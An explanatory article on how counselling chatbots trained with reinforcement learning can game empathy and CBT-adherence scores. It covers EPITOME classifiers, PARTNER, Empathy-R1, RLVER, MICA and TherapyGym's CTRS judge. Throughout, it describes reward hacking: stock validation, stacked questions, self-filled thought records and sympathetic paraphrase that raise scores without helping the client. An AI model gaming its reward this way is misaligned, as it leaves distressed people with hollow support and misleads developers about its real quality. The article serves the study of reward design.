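# How mental-health dialogue models game empathy and CBT-adherence rewards

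## How a counselling model is trained on a score

Mental-health dialogue models are language models that hold supportive or therapeutic conversations by text. Some are general chatbots that people turn to in distress, and others are specialised systems such as Ash and Therabot. In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) cite a randomized trial in which Therabot significantly improved symptoms of depression and anxiety. They and other developers want such models to follow cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking therapy that works on the links between what people think, feel and do.

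Programs can check arithmetic or test code, but they can't verify that a counselling reply helped the person who received it. Developers therefore build a scorer that grades replies for empathy or adherence to CBT, and they train the model to produce replies that score well. The score only approximates the quality of the counselling, and a model can raise its score without improving the counselling, or even while making it worse. Researchers call this reward gaming or reward hacking.

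### The training loop

A hypothetical client writes to a counselling chatbot, "I stumbled over one answer in my review, and now my boss thinks I'm useless."

The model that receives this message in training already knows how to converse. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how developers usually train a model to follow instructions, then collect people's preferences between replies and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimize the language model against that reward model. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), a team largely from the company Sword Health, followed this pattern for counselling in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They started from a publicly released chat model that had already been further fine-tuned for clinical appropriateness.

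1. The developers feed the policy, which is the model in training, a conversation that ends with the client's latest message.
2. The policy writes several replies to that one message. Random sampling makes them differ. Each reply is a rollout, and Baldo and colleagues used 16 per conversation.
3. The scorer gives every reply a number.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that replies above the group's average become more likely and replies below it less likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) works this way.
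5. The loop starts again with other conversations.

At 32 conversations per step and 200 steps, the run by Baldo and colleagues involved roughly 100,000 graded replies.

Fine-tuning on examples teaches a model to predict the next word of a text that somebody has already written. Reinforcement learning, as Lambert explains, works on the whole response and teaches the model which responses are better and which to avoid. Nobody has to write the ideal answer to the client with the review, but the score doesn't include reasons. If the best-scoring reply opened with "That sounds really hard" and then asked a sharp question, the update makes both more likely, even if only one of them raised the score.

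Some developers score whole sessions. Huang and colleagues had the policy talk to a simulated patient, a second language model that plays a person with given beliefs and symptoms. Each session had ten turns, five per side, and the scorer graded it only after the last turn. The policy held several sessions with each of about 13,000 patient profiles, and the algorithm compared sessions with the same patient. Scoring whole sessions suits therapy better, since much of a counsellor's skill shows only over several exchanges, but it means the policy's five replies share a single score.

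### Three kinds of scorer

Annotators label replies by how much empathy they express, for example none, a little or a lot, and a classifier learns to predict those labels for new replies. Developers then use the predicted label, or the probability the classifier assigns to it, as the reward.

A preference reward model starts from choices. Annotators compare two replies to the same conversation and pick the better one; for Baldo and colleagues the preferences came from clinical psychologists' annotations. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such choices into scores:

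P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here x is the conversation, y⁺ the reply the annotator preferred, y⁻ the one they rejected, and r the score. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the gap between the two scores into the probability that the annotator prefers y⁺. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Training the reward model adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as likely as possible. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every reply's score would leave the probabilities unchanged, and a score of 4 has no clinical meaning by itself. When the average score rises as the counselling model trains, the reward model is predicting that annotators would prefer the new replies to the old ones, and that prediction may be wrong.

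An LLM judge is a general language model prompted with a rubric, and it needs no training on labelled replies. Huang and colleagues' judge receives the full session, the rubric and sample utterances for each skill. It returns marks on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), which supervisors use to rate human therapists, along with four yes-or-no safety flags. The developers average or weight the marks and subtract a penalty for each flag.

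Developers disagree about which scorer suits counselling. Huang and colleagues object that preference labels are hard to interpret and cover the clinical side of therapy poorly. Baldo and colleagues object that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include, whereas a preference model can learn to reward qualities that are hard to put into words. Both objections are fair, because a preference model can reward a habit without anyone knowing, and a rubric can omit something that any clinician would notice.

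### What the client needs from a reply

Aaron Beck developed CBT in the 1960s, after noticing that his depressed patients often voiced thoughts with little basis. StatPearls (2026), a medical reference work, defines automatic thoughts as a person's immediate, unpremeditated interpretations of events. In its example, a friend passes in the hallway without a greeting. Someone who thinks "he hates me" gets upset and avoids the friend next time, while someone who thinks "he is in a hurry" carries on as before.

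Cognitive distortions are common errors in such thoughts. The only event in the client's sentence is the stumble, and her interpretation of it contains two distortions from the StatPearls list. She assumes she knows what her boss thinks, which is mind reading. She also draws a conclusion about herself as an employee from one answer, which is overgeneralization.

Rather than tell clients what to conclude, CBT therapists prefer guided discovery, in which questions help clients examine their thoughts and reach their own conclusions. The main tool is Socratic questioning, which *Potential Applications of Social Robots in Robot-Assisted Interventions for Social Anxiety* describes as a series of "carefully sequenced questions". The order matters because each question builds on the client's last answer. One patient quoted in *The Synergistic Process of Improvement in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy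 for Major Depression* said of her therapist, "She kind of led me to realize things for myself". Another remembered being asked how they could know for sure. The therapist's skill in questioning matters more than the number of questions. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy to adapt cognitive processing therapy (CPT MOST)*, a trial protocol for trauma therapy with veterans, calls for "respectful curiosity" and cites evidence that skill in this kind of questioning strongly predicts improvement in symptoms.

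In a thought record, the client does the same work in writing. *A randomized controlled trial to improve psychological detachment from work and well-being* describes an exercise in which participants pick a negative automatic thought, look at how it connects to their emotions, examine the evidence for and against it, and write more realistic alternatives. *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, an undated handout on the Massachusetts government's website, shows a completed log in which the event is a bad date, the thought is "I'll be alone forever", the feelings are sadness and hopelessness at 8 out of 10, and the counter-thought is that earlier dates have been fun. The client has to supply all of this, because only she knows how her other reviews went or how her boss's expression changed after the answer.

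According to the same handout, CBT disputes thoughts and leaves feelings alone. Clients do not always feel the difference. *A non-linear dynamical approach to belief revision in cognitive behavioral therapy* notes that challenging a belief may come across as emotionally invalidating, and that a client may replace "I'm anxious" with "I'm defective". Therapists therefore also validate, letting the client know that her reaction makes sense in her situation. Validation's calming effect is less certain than its popularity suggests. Kuo, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *The who and what of validation*, reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that invalidation escalates emotion, while validation may lower it or have no effect.

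Liu, Mu and colleagues (2026) report the best direct comparison for a case like this one in *Comparing researcher-curated AI-drafted feedback styles for negative automatic thought believability*. They asked 389 adults, mostly students, to imagine one of four everyday scenarios, such as faltering while speaking in public and thinking that others must have found the performance bad. Each participant then read one AI-drafted text, edited by the researchers, that offered neutral information, validation, Socratic questions, or validation followed by questions. All ratings ran from 1 to 7.

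| Text | Change in belief in the thought | Change in negative feeling | Perceived empathy | Felt pressured or preached at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral information | −0.29 | −0.25 | 3.56 | 3.00 |
| Validation | −0.58 | −0.74 | 5.71 | 2.67 |
| Socratic questions | −0.77 | −0.51 | 4.35 | 3.41 |
| Validation, then questions | −1.00 | −0.83 | 5.58 | 2.84 |

Questions weakened the belief more than comfort did, while comfort eased the feeling more than questions did. Combining them weakened the belief most, but its advantage over comfort alone in easing the feeling was too small to be reliable. Participants read a hypothetical scenario once and answered on scales the researchers wrote, so the results are limited evidence about a course of therapy. The empathy ratings are still directly relevant to training. A developer who rewarded perceived empathy alone would score validation without questions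 slightly higher than validation with questions, although validation alone shifted the belief little more than half as much. This is an inference from readers' ratings, and Liu and colleagues did not train a model on them.

A stock reply to the client with the review might read: "That sounds really hard, and your feelings are completely valid. It's understandable to feel this way when things don't go as planned. Remember to be kind to yourself. I'm here for you." This is warm, and she may feel a little better after reading it. But every sentence would suit a client who had been on a bad date just as well, and the reply does nothing to change her belief about her boss. She may even think "completely valid" applies to that belief.

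A specific reply might be: "Stumbling in front of the person who is judging your work feels rotten, and I can see why it's still with you. What did your boss say or do after that answer that you took to mean 'useless'?" The opening acknowledges the feeling and ties it to the stumble, without agreeing that the boss thinks badly of her. The single question asks for an observation, which mind reading skips. She may remember a frown, or that the boss moved on to the next point, and either answer gives the two of them something to examine.

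### Four drifts, and when they count as gaming

Training on a score can make replies less like the specific version in several ways, four of which matter most for empathy and CBT rewards. One is formulaic validation, in which the model acknowledges distress in phrases that would suit anyone, as in the stock reply above.

A model that uses rote question lists sends the client "What evidence do you have for this? Has it always been true? What are the odds? What would you tell a friend?" in one message. All four are sound CBT questions, and versions of them appear in the Massachusetts handout. But asking them together removes the sequence that helps the client discover things through questioning, and the client has to choose which to answer.

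In a templated thought record, the model answers the client's one sentence by filling in the situation, thought, feeling, evidence and balanced thought itself, so she does none of the work. Under "evidence against", it may write that her past reviews went well, which she never mentioned.

Hedging adds so many qualifiers to an observation that little of its meaning is left, as in "I could be wrong, and please tell me if this doesn't fit, but I wonder whether part of you might perhaps be assuming something here." Some tentativeness is appropriate, since a counsellor doesn't know what the boss thinks. It becomes a drift when the model hedges whether or not anything is uncertain.

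Any of these can be harmless in a single reply. Baldo and colleagues give the example of starting with "Okay", which is fine in one reply but not in most of them. The 20 behaviours that they identified and penalized during their main counselling run include stacked questions, hedged observations, and lengthy restatement of the client's words, which is similar to formulaic validation. Filled-in thought records are not among the 20, and the closest behaviour is giving an over-detailed list of instructions for an exercise.

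Reward gaming shows only over the course of training, so a canned phrase does not prove it. As a working definition, a model is gaming its reward when its training score rises while an independent measure of quality, not used in the reward, falls or stalls. Baldo and colleagues used a stricter version and looked for a benchmark score that falls as the reward-model score keeps rising. For counselling, they used the MindEval benchmark, in which one language model plays the patient and another rates the conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria.

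When the reward keeps rising, a fall in the independent score is better evidence of gaming than a plateau, which could also mean that the policy has learned what it can from the data or that the benchmark is too coarse to register further gains. MindEval can also miss gaming, because its ratings come from an LLM judge. If that judge rates warm boilerplate as highly as the reward model does, both scores will rise together. Blinded ratings by clinicians guard against this better, but they cost far more to collect at every stage of a run.

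## How empathy scores work and what they miss

A scorer reads the words of a reply, so it can directly measure only expressed empathy, meaning the warmth, understanding and interest that the words display. "I can see why it's still with you" expresses understanding even if the counsellor has misjudged what is bothering the client. *Multi-dimensional Evaluation of Empathetic Dialog Responses* (2024) separates the intentions that an utterance expresses from the empathy that people perceive in it, because an utterance's effect depends on the speaker, the listener and what came before. CBT also aims to change unhelpful beliefs, and the client with the review could feel thoroughly understood and still believe that her boss thinks she is useless.

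Developers have computed empathy rewards from classifiers, learned reward models and simulated clients' emotional states. Models can exploit each design with a different kind of easily produced text.

### Classifiers of expressed empathy

The best-known labelling scheme, EPITOME, comes from online peer support, where untrained volunteers answer people in distress. Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) described it in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*. It has three components, and a reply gets 0, 1 or 2 on each, for a total between 0 and 6. The paper's sample phrases all answer the post "I am about to have an anxiety attack".

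| Component | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions: warmth, compassion or concern that the supporter feels | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations: an understanding of the person's feelings and experiences | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations: questions about feelings and experiences that the post left out | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

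Replies that only give advice or facts score 0. Eight trained crowdworkers labelled 10,143 pairs of posts and replies from Reddit and the peer-support platform TalkLife. The team then trained a classifier for each component, built on RoBERTa, a language model of that period. On TalkLife, the classifiers matched the human label for 80% of replies on emotional reactions, 88% on interpretations and 87% on explorations. These figures somewhat overstate the classifiers' skill. About 73% of the TalkLife replies contained no exploration, so a program that always answered "none" would have matched the human label that often on that component.

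Each classifier receives both the client's post and the reply, but its accuracy depends little on the post. When Sharma and colleagues removed the post, accuracy fell by less than 1.5 percentage points on every component and both platforms. A measure that gives rare labels equal weight fell further, by eight points for explorations on Reddit, so the post does contribute something. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025), which still uses the EPITOME labels to test classifiers, cites a 2023 study by Lee and colleagues in which models tended to ignore the support seeker's words. A reward based on such a classifier gives a policy little incentive to tailor its replies to the client.

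The classifier's known errors include sometimes counting "You are not alone" as a strong interpretation, although the phrase contains no interpretation, and confusing offers such as "Do you want to talk?" with explorations. The human side of the scheme also has a loophole, because advice alone scores nothing but advice phrased as a question can count as exploration. When three volunteers rewrote replies using feedback from the model, the paper presented "Have you considered trying meditation?" as an improvement in exploration.

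The table below scores replies to the client with the review on an EPITOME-like scale. The marks are illustrative and were assigned by hand from the published definitions, not by a classifier. The first two rows are the stock and specific replies from the running example. The third adapts the three sample phrases for a strong score.

| Reply | Emotional reactions | Interpretations | Explorations | Total | Is the thought about the boss examined? |
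|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock: "That sounds really hard… I'm here for you." | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | No |
| Specific: "Stumbling in front of the person who is judging your work feels rotten… What did your boss say or do…?" | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Yes, the question starts on it |
| Adapted: "I feel really sad for you. That must have been humiliating. Are you feeling alone right now?" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | No |

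The scale rightly puts the specific reply above the stock one, because of its question. But the adapted reply gets full marks without mentioning the boss, the review or the stumble, and it would also suit a client who had been on a bad date. It doesn't examine this client's belief that her boss thinks she's useless, and the word "humiliating" may even strengthen that belief. A policy that already wrote the specific reply could gain two more points by saying it feels sad. Asking a better question wouldn't raise its score, because questions about loneliness and about the evidence both earn a 2.

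Feedback from real users would not have closed this gap. On TalkLife, replies with strong empathy drew 45% more likes from the people they answered than replies with none. Strong explorations were the exception, drawing 44% fewer likes but 47% more responses than replies without any exploration. A model trained on likes would therefore learn to stop asking exploratory questions.

### PARTNER, an early attempt to block generic empathy

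Much the same team turned the classifier into a reward a year later. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support*, trained PARTNER to edit volunteers' replies on TalkLife by inserting or replacing sentences. PARTNER grew out of GPT-2, a model far weaker than any current chatbot, and it rewrote single posts, so its results are history. Its reward is still worth taking apart, because the designers foresaw that a model could turn every reply into something like "That must have been really hard for you" and tried to prevent it:

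r = 1.0 · r_e + 10 · r_f + 0.1 · r_c + 0.1 · r_m

The empathy term r_e is the rewritten reply's EPITOME total minus the original's, so it ranges from −6 to 6. The other three terms protect text quality.

- Fluency: r_f = p(R̂)^(1/N), where R̂ is the rewritten reply, N its number of words, and p the probability that GPT-2 assigns to it. Ungrammatical strings such as "Scary it is manic being" are improbable and score low.
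- Coherence: r_c is the average probability, according to another classifier, that the new sentence belongs with its neighbours. That classifier learned from pairs of sentences taken from one reply and pairs that mixed in a sentence from elsewhere.
- Mutual information: r_m = ½ log p(R̂ | S) + ½ log p(S | R̂), where S is the client's post.

The last part of the mutual-information term discourages generic text. It measures how easily a language model could guess the client's post from the reply. "I understand how you feel" could answer millions of posts, so the chance of guessing the right one is tiny. "Stumbling in front of the person who is judging your work" reveals most of the client's message, so it scores better. The first part is less effective at this because it rewards replies that are likely given the post, and stock phrases are often likely.

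The protection each term could give depended on its weight. Rewritten replies ended with a perplexity of about 7.4. Fluency is the inverse of perplexity, so after weighting it contributed roughly 1.4 points, close to the average empathy gain of 1.64. Coherence could never contribute more than 0.1, so adding a sentence that didn't belong in the reply at all would still increase the total reward if it raised one empathy component by one level.

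The mutual-information term, meant to protect against generic text, had little measurable effect. When Sharma and colleagues trained a version without it, the specificity score fell from 0.9052 to 0.9045. A gap of 0.05 on that measure corresponded to a 90% preference among human raters. Wording was slightly more varied without the term. Reinforcement learning as a whole reduced variety. The number of different word pairs, as a share of all words, fell from 0.42 after supervised training to 0.38 at the end. That could be a small drift towards stock phrasing, but longer replies also lower this ratio.

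The classifier that supplied PARTNER's reward was also used to measure its empathy gain of 1.64, so that figure is not independent evidence. In an independent comparison, six graduate students in clinical psychology found PARTNER's rewrites more empathic and more specific than those of rival systems, but they preferred rewrites by people with clinical training to PARTNER's in 80–90% of cases.

In one published example, a person wrote that they overthink everything their friends say, disregard praise, take anything negative personally, and are sick of being so paranoid. PARTNER added the sentence "It's hard when you're with such people". The person had begun to doubt their interpretation of their friends, and the new sentence supported that interpretation. The classifier could not detect this problem. By EPITOME's definitions, the sentence looks like an improvement because it names a difficult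 experience sympathetically.

### Empathy-R1 and the effect of a pass mark

A learned reward model can score how well a reply fits the message it answers, rather than predict labels. *Empathy-R1* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used one to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer long posts from Chinese counselling sites and forums. Before each answer, the Qwen3 model writes a four-part analysis covering the person's emotions and context, the causes and beliefs behind them, what the person wants from the exchange, and a strategy for responding.

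The reward model converts the post q and the answer a into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measures how closely the two point in the same direction, which is their cosine similarity. It learned to do this from a triplet loss:

L = max(0, cos(E(q), E(a⁻)) − cos(E(q), E(a⁺)) + m)

E produces the embedding, a⁺ is a professional counsellor's answer, a⁻ is a bad answer, and m is a margin. If the margin is 0.2 and the good and bad answers have similarities of 0.7 and 0.6 with the post, the loss is 0.1, and training pushes the two similarities apart. Once the bad answer's similarity falls to 0.5, the loss is zero and that example no longer changes the model.

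What the reward model learns depends on the bad answers it is trained to reject. Yao and colleagues used answers with a mismatched emotion, generic sentences common in the corpus, and answers to other people's posts. For the client with the review, these might be a cheerful reply, "things will get better", and advice about a divorce. A model that can reject all three has learned to recognise the right topic and mood, and it should give the stock reply a low score, which is an advance on EPITOME. But none of the three is a warm, relevant answer that agrees with the client that her boss has written her off. The easiest way to get a high score is therefore probably to paraphrase the client's own message sympathetically, since a paraphrase almost always matches the original's topic and mood. This is an inference from the training examples, and Yao and colleagues did not test it.

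During reinforcement learning the similarity becomes a pass or a fail:

r_answer = 1 if cos(E(q), E(a)) > T, otherwise 0

A format reward adds another 1 if a text-matching rule finds the proper tags for all four layers of analysis and the answer. The rule doesn't check what is inside the tags, and the answer reward ignores the analysis too. The model can therefore write anything in the layer on causes and beliefs, where a CBT therapist would notice mind reading. The content of the analysis affects the reward only if it leads to an answer that passes.

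An answer that barely clears the pass mark earns the same reward as one that clears it easily. Yao and colleagues trained with GRPO in groups of four answers, where each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all four have the right format and three pass. The rewards are 2, 2, 2 and 1, so the advantages are about +0.58 for each answer that passed, however narrowly, and −1.73 for the one that failed. If all four pass, every advantage is zero, and the policy is trained only by a penalty that pulls it back towards the model it started from.

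Once a response passes, the policy gains nothing by pushing the similarity to extremes, where a learned scorer is least reliable. This limits one kind of gaming, but it also removes the incentive to improve a response that already passes. The policy can increase its reward only by passing more often, which encourages caution. A formula that passes for every client gets more reward than a varied approach that is sometimes excellent but fails one time in ten.

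Empathy-R1 shows no sign of having collapsed into such a formula. Its variety of wording rose during training, from 0.318 for the original model to 0.375. Twenty members of the public ranked six models' answers to 100 posts and put Empathy-R1 first 44.3% of the time, against 16.3% for the runner-up. They judged fluency, recognition of the person's dilemma, comfort and practical advice. The rankings are good evidence that people liked the answers, but weaker evidence about CBT, because nobody asked the raters whether an answer helped the person posting test a belief.

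### Scores from a simulated client's feelings

Another approach scores a reply by how the client feels after reading it, rather than by how empathic the wording looks. Training takes thousands of these ratings, too many to collect from real clients, so they come from simulated clients.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, a team at Tencent, gave each simulated client a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply the simulator writes down the client's inner thoughts and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100. The reward is the final score divided by 100:

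r = e_T / 100

The name stands for "reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards", but there is no correct answer to check the score against. The score is one language model's estimate of how a fictional person would feel. The simulator derives each change in the score from the persona, the goal and the conversation, through reasoning that a person can read, which makes the score easier to inspect than a reward model's output.

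Training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on the Sentient Benchmark from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on that benchmark in mid-2025. Its share of failed conversations fell from 76% to 9%. But the benchmark runs new scenarios on the same kind of simulator used in training, by default with the same language model playing the client. The results therefore show that the policy learned to please such simulated clients in general, but not whether it would please real people. Somewhat more independent evidence comes from a separate LLM judge, which also found improvement on five skills, including insight into the client's core problem.

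Wang and colleagues used eight hidden intentions for the simulated clients in their 500 training scenarios. In 66 scenarios, the client wants the other person to agree that the client was not at fault, and the policy would do best by agreeing. In 57 the client wants sincere praise for what they did, in 63 an attentive listener, and in 64 deep empathy, with the explicit condition that simple comfort is not enough. In these 250 scenarios, half of the training set, the policy could fully satisfy the client's wish without examining any of the client's thoughts. The other 250 clients want advice, critical analysis, guided self-reflection or an explanation of someone else's behaviour.

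Wang and colleagues also describe their default simulator as receptive, meaning it may respond well to general encouragement that doesn't address the client's goal. In their test, it reacted positively to 52% of supportive replies, compared with 33% for a stricter version that withheld more and required the reply to address its goal.

Training on stricter clients, the obvious remedy, lowered scores. The policy that wrote out its reasoning before each reply scored 66.4 after training on strict clients and 79.2 after training on receptive ones. Without the reasoning step, the scores were 19.8 and 61.7. Policies trained on receptive clients did better even when tested on strict ones, by 59.6 to 44.7 with reasoning. According to Wang and colleagues, this is probably because a client who rarely responds gives a weak model too little to learn from. The receptive-trained policies' performance with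 strict clients also counts against the simplest suspicion about RLVER, that it teaches only general encouragement, because a policy that had learned only that should have done badly with clients who don't accept it.

Over training, praise and what the paper calls deep empathy became much more frequent in the policy's replies, while advice and analysis of the problem stayed rare. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. They may be right, but their category of deep empathy is broad. It includes restating the problem and disclosing something that agrees with the client's view, as well as grasping the client's hidden intention. The rarity of analysis is a concern because analyzing the problem is a large part of CBT. Policies trained without the reasoning step tended to settle on safe replies such as "I'm here for you".

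Even with a perfectly realistic simulator, a reward based on how the client feels at the end would rank comfort above questioning, because comfort eased real readers' feelings more than questions did in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

### MICA's distance to a satisfied client

A single number for mood cannot record which of a client's needs a reply has met. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, tried to fix this, and they also wanted to credit individual replies, where RLVER had given each conversation a single score. They represent the client's unmet needs as a point with three coordinates, for cognitive, affective and proactive empathy. At the origin every need is satisfied. After each reply an LLM judge moves the point, and the reward is the distance it has covered towards the origin:

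φ(x, y, z) = √(x² + y² + z²)

r_t = φ(x_{t−1}, y_{t−1}, z_{t−1}) − φ(x_t, y_t, z_t)

Zhang and colleagues call r_t the incremental distance reward. Rewarding the distance itself would give a poor reply a good score whenever earlier replies had already helped the client. Rewarding the change in distance between turns avoids this. Ignoring discounting, the rewards over a conversation sum to the starting distance minus the final distance, so a policy can't increase its total reward by upsetting the client and then soothing her.

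Suppose, using invented numbers, that the client with the review starts at (3, 4, 0), a distance of 5. Her cognitive need, for understanding, is 3, and her affective need, for comfort, is 4. A comforting reply reduces the affective need by 2, which cuts the distance to about 3.6 and earns a reward of 1.4. A second comforting reply removes the remaining 2 but earns only 0.6, because the cognitive need now makes up most of the distance. If the judge kept counting comfort once the affective need reached zero, the point would overshoot and the reward would turn negative. As long as the judge scores the needs separately, reassurance alone leaves her at a distance of 3.

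The score depends on that condition. If the judge counts "I completely understand" as cognitive empathy, stock phrases can move the client all the way to the origin. Cognitive empathy is also narrower than what CBT requires. A reply could meet a client's need for cognitive empathy by accurately describing how it feels to be sure that a boss has lost respect for them, but none of the three coordinates would measure whether the client is still sure.

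Zhang and colleagues built their training environment from EMPA, a benchmark of long supportive conversations, and the gains are far larger on EMPA than on two other tests of emotional intelligence.

| Model | EMPA score | EmoBench accuracy | EQ-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 15.7 | 51.5% | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after MICA | 58.2 | 54.2% | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-32B before training | 68.9 | 56.5% | 74.0 |
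| Qwen3-32B after MICA | 84.2 | 58.2% | 75.7 |

A gap like this could arise because EmoBench and EQ-Bench test emotional reasoning in single exchanges, which training on long conversations need not improve that much. It could also arise because the policy learned what an EMPA-style judge rewards. Zhang and colleagues checked one version of this second explanation by training with three different judge models. The EMPA scores differed by at most 2.7 points, so the policy was probably not exploiting the quirks of one judge. All three judges could still share a bias, and language models may well all favor warm, fluent replies. Scores on EmoBench and EQ-Bench didn't fall, so these figures don't show gaming under the working definition.

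### When a high score is deserved

The weaknesses above make a high empathy score unreliable as proof of good counselling, but they don't make it a sign of bad counselling. Sharma and colleagues chose to measure expressed empathy partly because psychotherapy research has found that it correlates strongly with good outcomes. People on TalkLife were also 79% more likely to follow a volunteer after an empathic reply than after one without empathy.

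Validation can also help the questioning work, as it did for readers who received both in Liu and colleagues' study. A policy that learns during training to acknowledge the stumble before asking about the boss has probably improved, and its empathy score should rise.

For some clients, the right reply doesn't examine their thoughts. If someone whose father died last week writes "I can't believe he won't be there on Sunday", they have made no error in reasoning, and a counsellor who asked for evidence would do harm. "I'm so sorry. Sundays must feel unbearable right now. What were they like with him?" would rightly score close to full marks on the EPITOME scale. The adapted reply to the client with the review scored its six points using the same three moves.

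## How CBT-adherence scores work and what they miss

Adherence rewards are meant to measure what the counsellor does about the client's thoughts, which empathy scores leave out. Several research teams build them on the CTRS, a scale for rating human therapists. Trained raters score a whole session from 0 to 6 on each of the scale's 11 items, for a maximum of 66. Therapists in CBT trials conventionally need at least 40, according to *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications*.

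Adherence ratings measure whether the therapist used the prescribed techniques, while competence ratings also measure how skilfully the therapist used them. The difference matters to patients, as the title of one study indicates: *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder*. The CTRS is a competence scale, but a policy may gain marks for adherence more easily, because it is much easier to tell from a transcript that a technique was used than that it suited the client.

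### What earns marks on the scale

The scale defines the even-numbered scores, and raters use the odd numbers for cases in between. For agenda-setting, a therapist scores 0 for setting no agenda, 2 for a vague or incomplete one, and 4 for agreeing with the client on specific problems to work on. For a 6, the agenda must also fit the available time, and the therapist must set priorities and follow them.

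A vague agenda therefore earns a third of the marks. The revised scale, *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale-Revised* (Miller, 2022), similarly gives 0 to an item that is absent, 1 to one that is present but unsatisfactory, and 3 to one performed very well. On either scale, adding a poor version of a missing element can gain as much as making a good element excellent, and it is far easier. The revised scale also breaks each item into yes-or-no questions, which the Beck Institute credits with removing much of the subjectivity in scoring. These questions should help human raters agree, but if used as a reward, they would also give a policy a checklist to work through.

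Agenda, feedback and homework are the easiest elements of CBT to recognize in a transcript because they come with stock phrases such as "Today let's look at…", "Does that make sense?" and "This week, write down…". These phrases are also easy to produce. In *Cognitive Therapy Scale Rating Manual*, Young and Beck (1980) say that therapist and patient should choose together which problems to work on, and that the therapist should ask depressed patients to state the main points themselves, because they often claim to understand merely to comply. A chatbot that asks "Does that make sense?" and receives "I guess so" has not learned whether the client understood.

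Other items require the rater to make a judgment about this client. In guided discovery, Young and Beck want the therapist to resemble a skilled teacher, not a lawyer cross-examining a witness. A rater has to decide whether each question followed from the client's last answer and whether she reached the conclusion herself. The right technique also depends on the client. The client who thinks her boss finds her useless might examine what he did after her answer or test the belief by asking him for feedback. If he has insulted her for months, the belief may be accurate, and she may need help with the situation instead.

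### How closely an LLM judge follows clinicians

The most thorough attempt to turn the CTRS into a reward is TherapyGym, which Huang and colleagues at Stanford published in February 2026 and revised in March. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the judge and must cite evidence from the conversation for every score.

To check the judge, two licensed CBT practitioners rated 116 simulated sessions between them without knowing which model had played the therapist. Both rated about a fifth of the sessions, roughly 23, so that their ratings could be compared. The table gives the March figures. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Spearman's correlation is 1 when the judge and clinicians rank the sessions identically and 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

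| Item | What the rater looks for | Agreement between clinicians (alpha) | Judge–clinician correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Specific problems, chosen together | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Feedback | Checks on the client's understanding and reactions | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Understanding | A grasp of what the client says and implies | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | Warmth, genuineness, confidence, professionalism | 0.37 | 0.52 |
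| Collaboration | A client who takes an active part | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Pacing | Efficient use of time, at a speed the client can follow | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Guided discovery | Clients who draw their own conclusions | 0.23 | Not given |
| Focusing | Attention to the key thoughts or behaviours | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Strategy for change | Suitable CBT techniques | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Application of CBT techniques | Skilful use of those techniques | 0.35 | Not given |
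| Homework | Suitable tasks for the coming week | 0.70 | 0.59 |

The judge's average correlation with the clinicians is 0.56, close to the 0.58 between the two clinicians. Human raters also agree only moderately when they score human therapists. Huang and colleagues cite a reliability of 0.59 from a 1986 study, and the trained consultants in the study of clinicians' modifications reached 0.61. However, those consultants agreed on whether a therapist passed the 40-point threshold in 93% of 15 sessions, so the scale is better for separating adequate therapists from inadequate ones than for making fine distinctions. In the March version, Huang and colleagues also ran the judge on 133 sessions led by human clinicians, and its scores cleanly separated the sessions others had labelled high-quality from the low-quality ones.

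GRPO requires finer distinctions because it compares several sessions by the same policy with the same patient. The judge is weakest on agenda. Although an agenda is easy to spot, the judge's scores for its quality may differ from clinicians' scores. Young and Beck also warn of a halo effect, in which a rater who likes the therapist gives high marks on every item. An LLM judge that produces all its marks in one answer may well have the same weakness, so a warm, orderly manner could raise every mark.

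### The two items missing from the reward

Huang and colleagues dropped guided discovery and application of CBT techniques from the reward because the clinicians agreed too little about them. Their cut-off was 0.4. The remaining nine items form the set S in the reward for a session d:

R(d) = Σ_{i∈S} wᵢ · CTRSᵢ(d)/6 − Σ_{j=1..4} λⱼ · 1[safety violation j]

Dividing by 6 puts each mark on a scale from 0 to 1. The four safety violations are giving medical or medication advice and failing to address a crisis, abuse, or a serious impairment in daily life.

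In the March version, each skill weight w is 1 and each penalty λ is 0.1. Read literally, the formula sums the nine skill scores, so one more point on a single item adds 0.17, which outweighs the 0.1 deducted for missing a suicidal crisis. The developers probably averaged the scores instead, since their caption describes the training reward as a weighted average and the plot's axis ends at 0.7, while the untrained model's scores would already have summed to 1.42. With an average, the penalty is substantial, because one violation lowers the reward as much as losing 5.4 points on a single item.

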